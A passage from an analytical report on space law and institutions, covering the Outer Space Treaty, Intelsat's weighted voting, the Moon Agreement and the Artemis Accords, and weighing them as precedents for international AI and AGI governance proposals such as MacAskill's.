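Article IV restricts military activity more tightly on celestial bodies than in orbit. States may not build military bases, test weapons or hold manoeuvres on the Moon or planets. In orbit, they may not station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, but they may deploy conventional weapons and spy satellites. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead part of the way round the Earth before dropping it on a target. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary,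 maintained that this did not break the treaty because the missile never completed an orbit. The tests stopped in 1971. Buono cites a 1991 Russian military report suggesting that the programme slowed because the United States had no effective missile defence to evade, not because of international law.

Nobody is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since the treaty came into force, but the ban is under strain. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and in April of that year Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

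Article V calls astronauts "envoys of mankind" and requires states to help them in distress, return them promptly if they land in another country and warn other states of dangers to astronauts' lives. Article VIII keeps a crew under the jurisdiction of the state that registered the spacecraft, so the phrase does not make astronauts international officials.

Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those companies. Article VII makes states liable for damage. If a satellite that SpaceX launched from Florida hit a Chinese one, China could bring a claim against the United States.

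The treaty has no enforcement body. It creates no authority or secretariat, and no regular meeting at which its parties could vote. It neither collects nor distributes money. A state that fears harmful interference from another's plans may request consultations, but the treaty provides no court to settle the dispute. Amendments bind only the states that accept them, and any party can leave on a year's notice. COPUOS still discusses space law, but as a committee of the General Assembly it cannot impose rules.

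### Why so many states accepted it

COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties to the treaty at the start of 2025. Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*. About twenty other states have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

COPUOS also drafted the Moon Agreement of 1979 by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, yet it had only 17 parties at the same date. The way COPUOS wrote the 1967 treaty therefore cannot explain its success. The treaty exists because it served the superpowers' interests, leaving each free to do nearly everything it was planning. So many other countries joined because the treaty's duties were light. A country with no space programme gave up almost nothing, and Article I at least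 gave it a principle to cite.

Timing also helped, because negotiating early made it easier to leave the profitable uses of space for later. In 1966 nobody could mine the Moon, so there was no mining revenue to divide. Commercial communications satellites were already working, but the treaty made no special provision for them.

In April 2026, the United States delegate told COPUOS's legal subcommittee that the existing framework was effective and needed no further binding agreements on fundamental issues, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

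### The claim to the orbit above the equator

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it stays above the same point on the Earth and a fixed dish can remain pointed at it. Positions in this geostationary orbit are scarce because satellites too close together on the same frequencies interfere. In December 1976 eight equatorial states, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogotá and claimed the stretches of the orbit above their territory. They argued that because the Earth's gravity creates the orbit, it was a natural resource of the countries below and not part of outer space, a term the treaty had never defined. They declared the stretches above the high seas to be the common heritage of mankind.

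The Bogotá Declaration won almost no support. Its argument from gravity would have removed far more than one orbit from the treaty, because gravity governs every orbit, including the Moon's. The claim also contradicted Article II of the treaty, which Ecuador had ratified in 1969, although Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya had not yet done so. The claimants had no way to remove a satellite whose owner ignored them, and most of them eventually stopped pressing the claim.

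When Colombia ratified the treaty in 2024, it attached a statement that its segment of the geostationary orbit was part of Colombia. The Dutch Treaty Database records objections from ten states in 2025, including Russia, the United States and Mexico. These objections are fairly good evidence that states still take non-appropriation seriously, though they gave up nothing by objecting.

The equatorial states' complaint about fairness had more success at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Normally a government notifies the ITU of a planned satellite and has to avoid interfering with those already registered, so early users get the best positions. Developing countries feared that none would be left for them. In 1973 the ITU's members had recognised the orbit as a limited natural resource to which all countries should have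 equitable access. In 1977 they allotted countries outside the Americas positions and channels for television satellites in advance. A 1988 plan gave every member at least one reserved position, in certain frequency bands, for communications satellites serving its own territory.

An allotment gives a country the right to use an orbital position but not ownership of it, so the allotments were compatible with Article II. They guaranteed poor countries reserved positions, which the Outer Space Treaty had not done, but only in the planned bands. In other bands, early filing still brings an advantage. A reserved position also does little for a country that cannot pay for a satellite.

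### The 1996 declaration on benefits

Developing countries also tried to make the promise in Article I more concrete by getting space powers to accept a duty to share technology and assist other states. In December 1996, after years of argument, the General Assembly adopted a declaration on cooperation in space for the benefit of all states, with particular regard to developing countries.

The declaration leaves each state free to decide every aspect of its participation in space cooperation, on terms that both sides accept. It encourages capable states to help others develop their own space programmes, but says contracts must respect intellectual property. It is not binding and sets no minimum amount of money, data or training that states must provide. A space power could comply by continuing whatever cooperation it already found useful.

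### Harding's case for early agreement

In *Lessons from history* (2020), Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, argues that the treaty should encourage people who want international rules for AI. Two rivals that seemed close to nuclear war agreed on principles for a powerful technology whose course nobody could predict, so she thinks tension between the United States and China need not rule out agreement on AI. She sees the treaty's narrowness as a strength because the negotiators settled what they could and had a legal framework in place before anyone walked on the Moon. She concedes that the treaty does not deal with debris or modern military plans, that it will probably not last as a framework, and that its lessons do not simply carry over to the present.

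She also says the treaty's drafters failed to foresee private companies, which is only partly right. They did not expect companies as capable as SpaceX, but Article VI applies to such companies.

The treaty's usefulness as a precedent for AI depends on what the superpowers gave up in 1967 and on whether a similar promise about AI would require as little sacrifice.

| Duty | Cost to the superpowers in 1967 | Nearest counterpart in AI |
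|---|---|---|
| Claim no territory (Article II) | Small at the time, potentially larger after a landing | No close one, since AI has no territory to claim |
| Put no nuclear weapons in orbit (Article IV) | Some, though missiles on the ground worked better | Keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons |
| Build no bases and test no weapons on the Moon (Article IV) | Almost none, as nobody had been there | Ban a kind of AI system that nobody can yet build |
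| Help astronauts and report dangers (Article V) | Small, and both sides gained | Warn other countries about dangerous faults in AI systems |
| Supervise companies and answer for them (Articles VI and VII) | Small, as few companies worked in space | License AI developers and pay for harm they cause abroad |

Critics at the time doubted the treaty's value. The *Chicago Tribune* saw nothing to gain from a military installation on the Moon, and the *New York Times* thought the treaty's benefits were more psychological than practical. Buono thinks such critics underrated the treaty, because leaders of the US Air Force had seriously wanted weapons in space and the treaty gave their opponents a rule to cite. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is therefore the best evidence for Harding, since the superpowers could have broken it within a few years. Yet this ban too covered an inferior weapon. Cyrus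 Vance, defending the treaty for the Johnson administration, admitted to senators that the Soviet Union could secretly orbit a few warheads, but judged that so few would not matter. Governments could not be as relaxed about a hidden AI system, because its owner could easily make many copies.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Harding could fairly reply that such promises are worth securing early because they may bind later, when governments are tempted to break them. Article II has worked this way so far. The United States landed on the Moon two and a half years after signing the treaty and made no claim to territory there.

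Of the treaty's provisions, Article VI would carry over most directly to AI, but the commitment would be much more demanding. In 1967 governments ran nearly all space activity, so promising to supervise companies was easy. Private companies now build the most capable AI systems, so a government that made the same promise would immediately have to start licensing some of its country's most valuable firms.

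Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation raised a related objection in an interview with Quartz, saying that businesses already use AI everywhere, which was not true of rockets in the 1960s. He also argued that any fixed set of rules would soon be wrong or out of date, so governments need a body that can revise them. The space treaty's history supports this second point, because when China shot down one of its own weather satellites in 2007, other states found nothing in the treaty that clearly forbade it.

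## Intelsat: a world satellite system owned by its users

While COPUOS was debating principles for outer space, the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, in August 1964 to build and own a single commercial network of communications satellites that every country could use. The preamble of its permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), has the phrase "for the benefit of all mankind", but Article V gives the financial interest in the system to the members that invested in it. Votes on running the system followed members' financial shares, and a country that invested nothing had no claim on the earnings, so Intelsat was not a common heritage regime. It is included here because 148 countries eventually joined a system whose first rules a few rich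 ones had written, and because it has become a model for an international AI project.

### Why the United States shared its lead

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest argument for Intelsat as a model and recounts its founding. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. In 1960 AT&T, which handled nearly all international calls from the United States, told the federal regulator that it planned its own satellite system. AT&T was working on satellites that move across the sky, which need expensive ground stations, and most of the profitable traffic ran between America and Europe. The government wanted a system that would reach developing countries and win them over before the Soviet Union did.

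In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with a public mandate to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone companies and the general public each got half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Within a month the government had decided to keep the negotiations away from the UN, because it feared the Soviets would delay them there and expected most countries to want one vote each.

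The United States bargained instead with the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc. It insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. They accepted an interim agreement that favoured the United States in return for a promise of talks on a permanent one. Both sides expected the American lead to have shrunk by then.

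### What 61 percent of the votes could do

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original shares of nineteen countries. Comsat, acting for the United States, had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and the Vatican 0.05. Negotiators based the shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Some histories mention only eleven founders because the agreement took legal effect for only eleven of the first signatories, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

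The agreement put the cost of the system at $200 million, and each member paid its share, so Comsat owed about $122 million and Britain about $17 million. Anyone who used the satellites paid a charge, part of which repaid the investors, with a return, in proportion to their shares. A member that owned 5 percent of the system and made 5 percent of the calls would get back roughly what it had paid towards the capital.

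Comsat, the largest owner, also managed the system for all the others. It chose contractors and operated the satellites under a committee of members, which had to approve any contract above $500,000. A member needed a 1.5 percent share, alone or combined with others, for a seat on the committee.

Suppose that in 1964 Comsat, the largest member with 61 points, wanted a particular satellite design. Design was one of fourteen subjects on which the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by 12.5 points, so Comsat needed 73.5. Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) could bring it only to 69.5, so it had to win over some Europeans, such as Britain and France together. But if the committee was still deadlocked after sixty days, the required margin for the first global system fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly that many between them, while Britain alone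 would have left Comsat a tenth of a point short. The Europeans could therefore delay the design for two months but couldn't stop it if those three countries supported Comsat.

On subjects outside the fourteen, Comsat could win a vote alone, provided members with another 8.5 points attended the meeting. The other members could not pass anything against it, because together they held 39 percent of the vote.

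The agreement also protected the American majority as membership grew. New members could take at most 17 percent between them, and every founder gave up the same proportion of its share to make room, so the American share couldn't fall below about 50.6 percent. (Forethought puts the original share at 60.1 percent, which looks like an error, since that share could have fallen below half.) The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but this is weak evidence of harmony because members already knew who would win a vote.

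Algeria, India and Indonesia signed the interim agreement, although they had taken no part in the talks and could expect only a small share of the votes. They gained access to a network they couldn't have built themselves, and they could leave on three months' notice.

### The permanent agreements of 1973

Talks on Intelsat's permanent agreements opened in Washington in 1969. Abbott Washburn, who took part, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that the central issue was how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". A compromise package from Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970, and the agreements came into force in February 1973.

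Intelsat's permanent agreements kept Comsat as manager only until 1979 and tied each member's share to its use of the satellites. All users paid the same rate for the same kind of service. Each government had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, which discussed general policy and decided on amendments to the treaty. A board of about twenty governors ran the daily business. Governors voted in proportion to the shares they represented, and none could cast more than 40 percent of the votes.

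Under the board's voting rules, the United States, represented by Comsat, could no longer pass or block a matter of substance alone. Such a decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however small their shares. If Comsat had the full 40 percent, it could stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but on a board of twenty, seventeen governors could still overrule it. It therefore needed three allies to block a decision. To pass one by weight of votes, it needed at least three allies with 26.7 percent between them.

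It accepted this loss partly because it had already made the choices it cared about most, including Intelsat's adoption of geostationary satellites, which work with simple ground stations. The Americans also gave way on competition. They had wanted to keep ruling out regional systems, but the permanent treaty let members set them up after consulting Intelsat, whose Assembly could only make recommendations. Levy (1975) argued in *INTELSAT* that once governments understood the full potential of satellites, a single agency could no longer accommodate all their political interests.

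### Growth, competition and sale

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, began service over the North Atlantic in 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. Global coverage came in 1969, about two years later than the interim agreement had planned, but in time to broadcast the Moon landing. According to an anniversary booklet by Comsat (1978), membership had by then passed 100, about 120 countries and territories used the system full-time, and satellites carried about two-thirds of transoceanic communications. The price of a call from New York to London had fallen from $12 to $5 or less. The growth in membership and coverage is not in doubt, but Comsat was praising its own work, and new undersea cables may also have helped to lower prices.

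The Soviet Union founded its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. It stayed small, partly because Soviet satellite technology lagged and most of the country's long-distance calls were domestic. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, so the Soviet Union's absence did it little harm.

The US General Accounting Office's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996) reports that by 1996 Intelsat had 139 members and 24 satellites, and Comsat's share had fallen to 19 percent. By 2001 Comsat's share was 21.8 percent, and the second-largest owner was India's international telephone company, with 5.4 percent, ahead of the French and British companies. Because shares were tied to use, power had gradually moved towards countries that made more calls.

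The United States had meanwhile turned against the monopoly it had created. In 1984 it began letting American companies compete with Intelsat, and from 1988 fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat paid little tax and that nobody could sue it, while its managers thought its member governments took too long to make decisions. Developing countries were the most reluctant to change Intelsat. State Department officials told the auditors that many governments feared losing basic telephone service at reasonable rates. A Treasury official replied that no private satellite company had ever refused to serve a country.

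On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company registered in Bermuda and gave its members shares in proportion to their investments (GAO, *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act*, 2004). A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to ensure that the company kept serving poor and dependent countries. The Luxembourg satellite company SES bought Intelsat in July 2025 and took over these service obligations. ITSO (2026) lists 149 member states, including China and Russia, and membership is free.

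The words "common heritage" entered the treaty only with this restructuring. The amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* applies them to radio frequencies and orbital positions registered on behalf of the member states. Here the phrase means a heritage shared only by those states, and it gives mankind as a whole no rights.

### An Intelsat for AGI

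MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match the best human experts at practically all economically valuable mental work. Earlier writers had usually looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar consider Intelsat a closer match because AGI, like satellite communications, would be strategically important but have mainly commercial uses. They take three lessons from Intelsat's early years: start with a few allies, sign an interim agreement quickly, and weight the votes so that the United States leads but needs support for important decisions. They consider Intelsat a promising model if governments centralise AGI development, but don't argue that governments should do so.

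In January 2026 MacAskill published a much more detailed design, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He calls it work in progress from a line of research he doesn't plan to continue, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project.

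The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, half divided equally and half by population. Companies and additional member countries could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no vote.

| | Interim Intelsat (1964) | Permanent Intelsat (1973) | MacAskill's design (2026) |
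|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 percent, never below half | At most 40 percent | 52 percent |
| Could the US pass ordinary decisions alone? | Yes, if enough others attended | No | Yes |
| Needed for major decisions | US votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some subjects after sixty days | Two-thirds of votes and four governors, or all but three governors | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
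| Could the US block alone? | Yes | No | Yes |

The design is closer to the Intelsat of 1964 than to that of 1973, but it gives allies a firmer check than the Europeans had. Any four founders could permanently block a major decision, such as what values to train into the AI or whether to release it. This rule may matter more than the two-thirds majority, which the United States could reach alone if companies bought all the equity on sale and only the remaining equity counted in votes. Its 52 percent stake would then carry 67.5 percent of the votes.

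In 1964 the United States accepted checks on its control of Intelsat because it needed foreign governments to permit ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and because a system imposed by one country would have spoiled the propaganda victory. For AGI, MacAskill lists benefits to the United States such as shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or close their markets to American AI. He admits that such threats look far-fetched today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. The allies would join because the alternative could be an American AGI over which they had no control. Unlike Open Global Investment, a proposal to spread ownership of AI companies, his design puts governments in charge.

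### Objections and replies

AI is harder to keep secret than satellite technology was. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run it. Intelsat's members could use inventions from jointly funded contracts free of charge in equipment for the system, but the interim agreement excluded rockets, whose technology was also used in nuclear missiles. Intelsat is therefore a precedent for sharing the civilian part of a technology while the leading country keeps the dangerous part to itself, and it may not be possible to separate AGI in this way. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest full access for a small circle and limited access for everyone else. MacAskill would also encrypt the weights and split them among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them, and give every founder's leaders a switch to shut down the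 data centres. If technically feasible, the encryption scheme would protect the stored weights well. But the weights have to be usable while the model runs, and half the data centres would be in the United States, where a determined government might disable the switches.

The founding group also leaves out China and most of the world. MacAskill concedes that it is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to achieve real international control. China could join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and some equity. Most countries would get little equity. Nigeria, with nearly 3 percent of the world's population, would get roughly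 0.2 percent, below the 1 percent needed for a seat on the board.

Intelsat also began with a narrow group, but it never required outsiders to stop building satellites. The Soviet Union could run Intersputnik without disrupting other countries' telephone calls. MacAskill's project, however, depends on China giving up its most advanced AI work, and would cut China off from AI-related trade if it refused. China would lose a great deal by accepting those terms, unlike a country with no AI industry. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that including China could reduce the risk of a race or a war, but they expect a small group of allies to reach agreement faster.

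American dominance was easier to tolerate in Intelsat because everyone expected it to fade. MacAskill's draft treaty likewise promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. But the American share of Intelsat fell as other countries used the satellites more, while his design fixes the American share at 52 percent. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its lead in AI is growing. They reply that the United States depends on its allies more than it did in the 1960s, above all for chips. That gives the allies considerable bargaining power, which they would do well to use before AGI exists, because a country with AGI might soon be able to make its own chips.

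Intelsat also sold a service, while an AGI project would hold power over people who bought nothing from it. Intelsat's customers could switch to cables, and many did when cables became cheaper. The AGI project is meant to have a monopoly, at least for a time, so that its members can slow down when development becomes dangerous. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the larger stakes make agreement easier, since even a small fraction of AGI's benefits could be enormously valuable. That is a good reason for governments to sign, but it doesn't show that the project would have a right to rule those who didn't. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the consent of nine democracies would count for a lot, but outsiders would also need a way to challenge what the project did, which shares without a seat on the board would not give them.

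MacAskill says concentration of power is one of his main hesitations about the idea. He and Hadshar also leave open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage over the others. Intelsat's founders never faced that problem, because no member could use telephone satellites to overpower the rest.

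## The Moon Agreement and the dispute over space resources

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was the first treaty to call a place the common heritage of mankind. It dealt with space mining, an industry that did not yet exist, and postponed deciding how to divide the proceeds, whereas Intelsat's founders had settled that question shortly before their business started. No country that launches its own astronauts has joined the agreement, and since 2015 the United States and others have been developing rival rules that let companies keep what they extract.

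### What the agreement added

According to Dula, the Soviet Union asked the UN for a Moon treaty in May 1971, a year after Argentina had submitted a draft. The legal subcommittee of COPUOS, the UN's space committee, worked on the text from 1972 to 1979. Mining was one of the hardest subjects, and the Space Studies Institute counts almost thirty drafts of the provisions on natural resources by April 1978.

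Much of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) repeats or tightens the Outer Space Treaty. Despite its name, it covers every celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. Parties must report the purpose and location of each lunar mission soon after launch and must avoid disrupting the Moon's environment. Scientists may take samples and use lunar materials to support their missions. Any party may inspect another's bases after reasonable notice, without the condition of reciprocity that the superpowers had agreed on in 1966.

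Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No state, company or person can own the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". The words "in place" leave a gap, because the article doesn't specify who owns a resource, such as ice, once it has been extracted.

Article 11 also obliges the parties to set up an international regime to govern exploitation of the Moon's resources when it "is about to become feasible". The regime must provide for orderly and safe development, rational management, wider opportunities to use the resources, and "equitable sharing" of the benefits among the parties. The sharing must give special consideration to the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

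Suppose an Australian company found ice near the lunar south pole and planned to sell it as rocket fuel. Australia is a party to the Moon Agreement, so it would have to supervise the company and, as far as practicable, tell the UN and the public about the ice. Once mining looked likely, Australia would have to negotiate a regime to govern it with the other parties. An American company mining next to the Australian one would need US government supervision under the Outer Space Treaty, but would have no duty to share anything.

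### What it left undecided

States deliberately left the regime to be worked out later, as exploitation became feasible, according to the *Study of the drafting history of the Moon Agreement* from UNOOSA, the UN's space office. A Brazilian amendment late in the talks tied the meaning of common heritage to the agreement's own provisions, above all the promise of this future regime. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* points out that the principle's exact meaning remains unknown because nobody has created the regime.

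The agreement has no test for when exploitation is "about to become feasible". A review conference can take up the question, but only if a third of the parties request one and a majority agree. The agreement also has no rules on who would vote in the new regime or how to weigh poor countries' needs against explorers' efforts. A regime could arguably fit the text whether it gave miners nine-tenths of the proceeds or one-tenth.

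Governments also disagreed about whether anyone could mine in the meantime. The American delegate said that the text imposed no moratorium and allowed experiments and pilot operations. Opponents replied that he had in effect admitted that full-scale mining must wait. Article 11 supports the delegate on the narrow point, since it contains no explicit ban and requires only that all resource activities be compatible with the regime's purposes. But that requirement would give other parties grounds to complain about a miner who shared nothing.

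### The campaign in Washington

All 47 members of COPUOS approved the agreement, and the General Assembly adopted it on 5 December 1979 without a vote. Fukushima (2026) argues that the committee's use of consensus helped make adoption possible even without the superpowers' support. A government can let a text through a committee to avoid a quarrel and then not ratify it, because approval at that stage creates no obligation.

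Opposition in the United States began before the vote. The L5 Society, a group of about 3,500 people who wanted humans to live and work in space, hired a Washington lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, to fight the agreement. Ratiner had been the principal American negotiator on deep-seabed resources for four years, and according to the Multinational Monitor (1980), he had also represented Kennecott Copper, a mining company, during the seabed talks.

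Ratiner (1979), in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, told a congressional subcommittee that the seabed talks had already shown what common heritage would mean on the Moon. Delegates to those talks had spent ten years turning the same principle into detailed rules. He matched phrases in Article 11 to the rules that he said negotiators had drawn from similar wording.

| Wording in Article 11 | What Ratiner said it had become in the seabed draft |
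|---|---|
| No property in resources "in place" | Access and title only through an international authority |
| An "international regime" | An authority dominated by an assembly with one vote per country |
| "Orderly and safe development" and "rational management" | Limits on how much anyone could produce |
| "Expansion of opportunities" | A cap on any one country's share of the mines |
| "Equitable sharing" | International taxes and compulsory transfer of technology |

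He also argued that the United States was getting nothing in return. In the seabed talks it had accepted common heritage in exchange for freedom of navigation for its warships and submarines, but the Outer Space Treaty already guaranteed free movement in space. He thought the agreement would stop private mining even without a legal moratorium. A company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars over fifteen or twenty years before it could mine anything. If success would only lead to another decade of negotiations over who got the proceeds, no company would start, and exploitation would never be "about to become feasible".

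Ratiner's most effective argument was his comparison with the seabed, but there he was predicting future negotiations rather than interpreting the agreement. He reproduced Article 11 in full, but when he argued that its sharing clause favoured developing countries, he left out the words that also give special consideration to explorers' efforts. The Heritage Foundation's *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space* went further and said the agreement calls for an international public enterprise to develop the Moon's resources, but the text mentions no such enterprise.

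The agreement's defenders relied on Brazil's amendment, which they took to mean that the seabed draft had no bearing on the Moon. A Senate staff member quoted in *Moon Treaty Update* (Henson, 1980) warned that international judges would still look at how other treaties used the phrase "common heritage of mankind". Ratiner thought investors would not rely on the legal distinction anyway, because most governments already had a settled idea of what common heritage meant in practice.

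Industry joined the campaign. United Technologies, an aerospace conglomerate, said in newspaper advertisements that the treaty would result in "socializing the moon", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. In October 1979 the two senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, wrote to the secretary of state opposing the draft. President Carter ordered a review, Time reported in *Moon treaty stirs a storm*. By March 1980, Henson wrote in the Society's magazine, no member of Congress had publicly supported the agreement.

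A Senate subcommittee held hearings that July. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), which Ratiner's office wrote, is a partisan account but reports the other side's arguments. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, testified that the agreement would not oblige the United States to join a mining regime it found unsatisfactory. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, described his attitude to the agreement as "massive indifference". He thought lunar mining was technically possible but far too expensive, and he preferred not to write rules for an activity until it was feasible. The space lawyer Eilene Galloway, who had studied the agreement for the committee, said the future regime could just as well resemble Inmarsat, the organisation for satellite communication with ships. Inmarsat's members, like Intelsat's, voted largely according to how much they had invested.

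Owen conceded that the United States would not sign that year. Carter lost the election in November, and his review committee never reported. Under Ronald Reagan, officials called the agreement a "dead issue", according to L5 News' *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982).

The L5 Society took the credit, and its lobbying probably did delay the decision until after the election. Whether the lobbying changed the final result is less clear. Reagan's administration also opposed the seabed treaty, which had nothing to do with space settlement, and would very likely have rejected the Moon Agreement even without a lobbying campaign.

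The Soviet Union also never signed the Moon Agreement, although it had originally asked for a Moon treaty. A UN official cited by the Multinational Monitor expected the Soviet Union to sign once the United States did. Venezuela said it was also waiting for the United States, and did not join until 2016.

The agreement needed only five ratifications to come into force. These came from countries that could not launch their own spacecraft: the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and finally Austria. The agreement took effect on 11 July 1984.

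### Seventeen parties and one withdrawal

The Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon had 17 parties in January 2025, according to the UN Treaty Collection. Besides the five founders and Venezuela, they include Australia, Belgium, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Pakistan and Türkiye. France and India, which both have their own rockets, signed in the early 1980s but have not ratified.

Saudi Arabia is the only party to have left the Moon Agreement. It joined in 2012, gave notice on 5 January 2023 and ceased to be a party a year later. The government gave the UN no reason, and *Space Law of Saudi Arabia* (2023) describes the official reasons as "yet to be revealed". Six months before giving notice, Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space. Finnigan (2023), writing for a group that campaigns to protect historic sites on the Moon,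 suggests that the Saudis left because of Article 11's rules on mining. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, found the decision unsurprising given the country's growing space industry and its participation in the Accords.

These explanations are plausible, but the Accords did not require Saudi Arabia to leave the Moon Agreement. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have signed the Accords and remain parties to the agreement. The Saudi government may have wanted to remove a legal doubt that could put off investors, or simply to please the United States. It gave up very little by leaving, since the agreement had never produced any benefits to share.

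### National laws and the Artemis Accords

While the international regime remained unwritten, individual countries made their own rules. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell resources they recover in space, subject to government supervision and the country's international obligations. The law states that this is not a claim of sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in July 2017, a year before it had a space agency, and its government bought a stake in Planetary Resources, an American company that planned to mine asteroids.

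Both laws treat minerals in space roughly like fish on the high seas, which belong to whoever takes them. The wording of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't settle whether it allows this. Supporters say it does, because Article II forbids claims to territory and does not mention extracted materials. Opponents answer that mining uses up the territory itself, and that a right to sell the Moon piece by piece undermines the ban on owning it.

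In April 2020 President Trump signed an executive order stating that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons. It directed the secretary of state to seek agreements with other countries on using space resources, and to object if anyone treated the Moon Agreement as customary law.

The Artemis Accords followed that October. They are political commitments, not a treaty, and accompany NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* quotes the clause on mining, under which extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Accords ask signatories to share scientific data but not the proceeds of mining. They also provide for safety zones around operations, where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid interference. Such zones are sensible engineering practice where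 there is ample space, but a zone around one of the few craters with accessible ice could come close to a claim to the crater.

Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Artemis Accords on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Accords gained more than four times as many members in six years as the Moon Agreement did in over forty. The comparison somewhat overstates support for the Accords, because signing a non-binding text needs no vote in parliament and brings a country closer to NASA. Still, many governments have now publicly accepted that mining the Moon need not break the Outer Space Treaty, and that will count in any argument about how to interpret the treaty.

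China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they announced their own base, the International Lunar Research Station, which they plan to build near the lunar south pole in the 2030s. Their partners include Pakistan and Venezuela, which are both parties to the Moon Agreement, but China and Russia are not. Neither this project nor the US-led Artemis program operates under a common heritage regime.

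### The UN working group

The dispute returned to COPUOS in 2017, when Belgium got space resources onto the legal subcommittee's agenda. Some delegations thought existing law was enough and that a formal group might hold back innovation, so the subcommittee did not create a working group until 2021. By then an informal group of experts in The Hague had published "building blocks" for international rules, which became a main reference for the talks.

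*Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) sorts the papers that governments and observer organisations sent to the working group in its first years, and finds two main camps. In one, Russia, Belarus and China wanted to prevent a system of first come, first served, because useful deposits are limited and lie in particular places. Russia argued that resources should keep their international status even after extraction, a position incompatible with the American and Luxembourg laws. China wanted governments to supervise private companies effectively.

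Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Belgium and other Western countries preferred flexible rules that would give companies legal certainty. They accepted benefit-sharing, but mainly as access to information, joint ventures and perhaps an international fund with voluntary contributions. Australia defended safety zones. Belgium was more critical than its allies, warning that rules made by one country or a small group did not fit the space treaties and could deepen inequality. New Zealand and several European governments pointed to possible environmental harm in space and on Earth.

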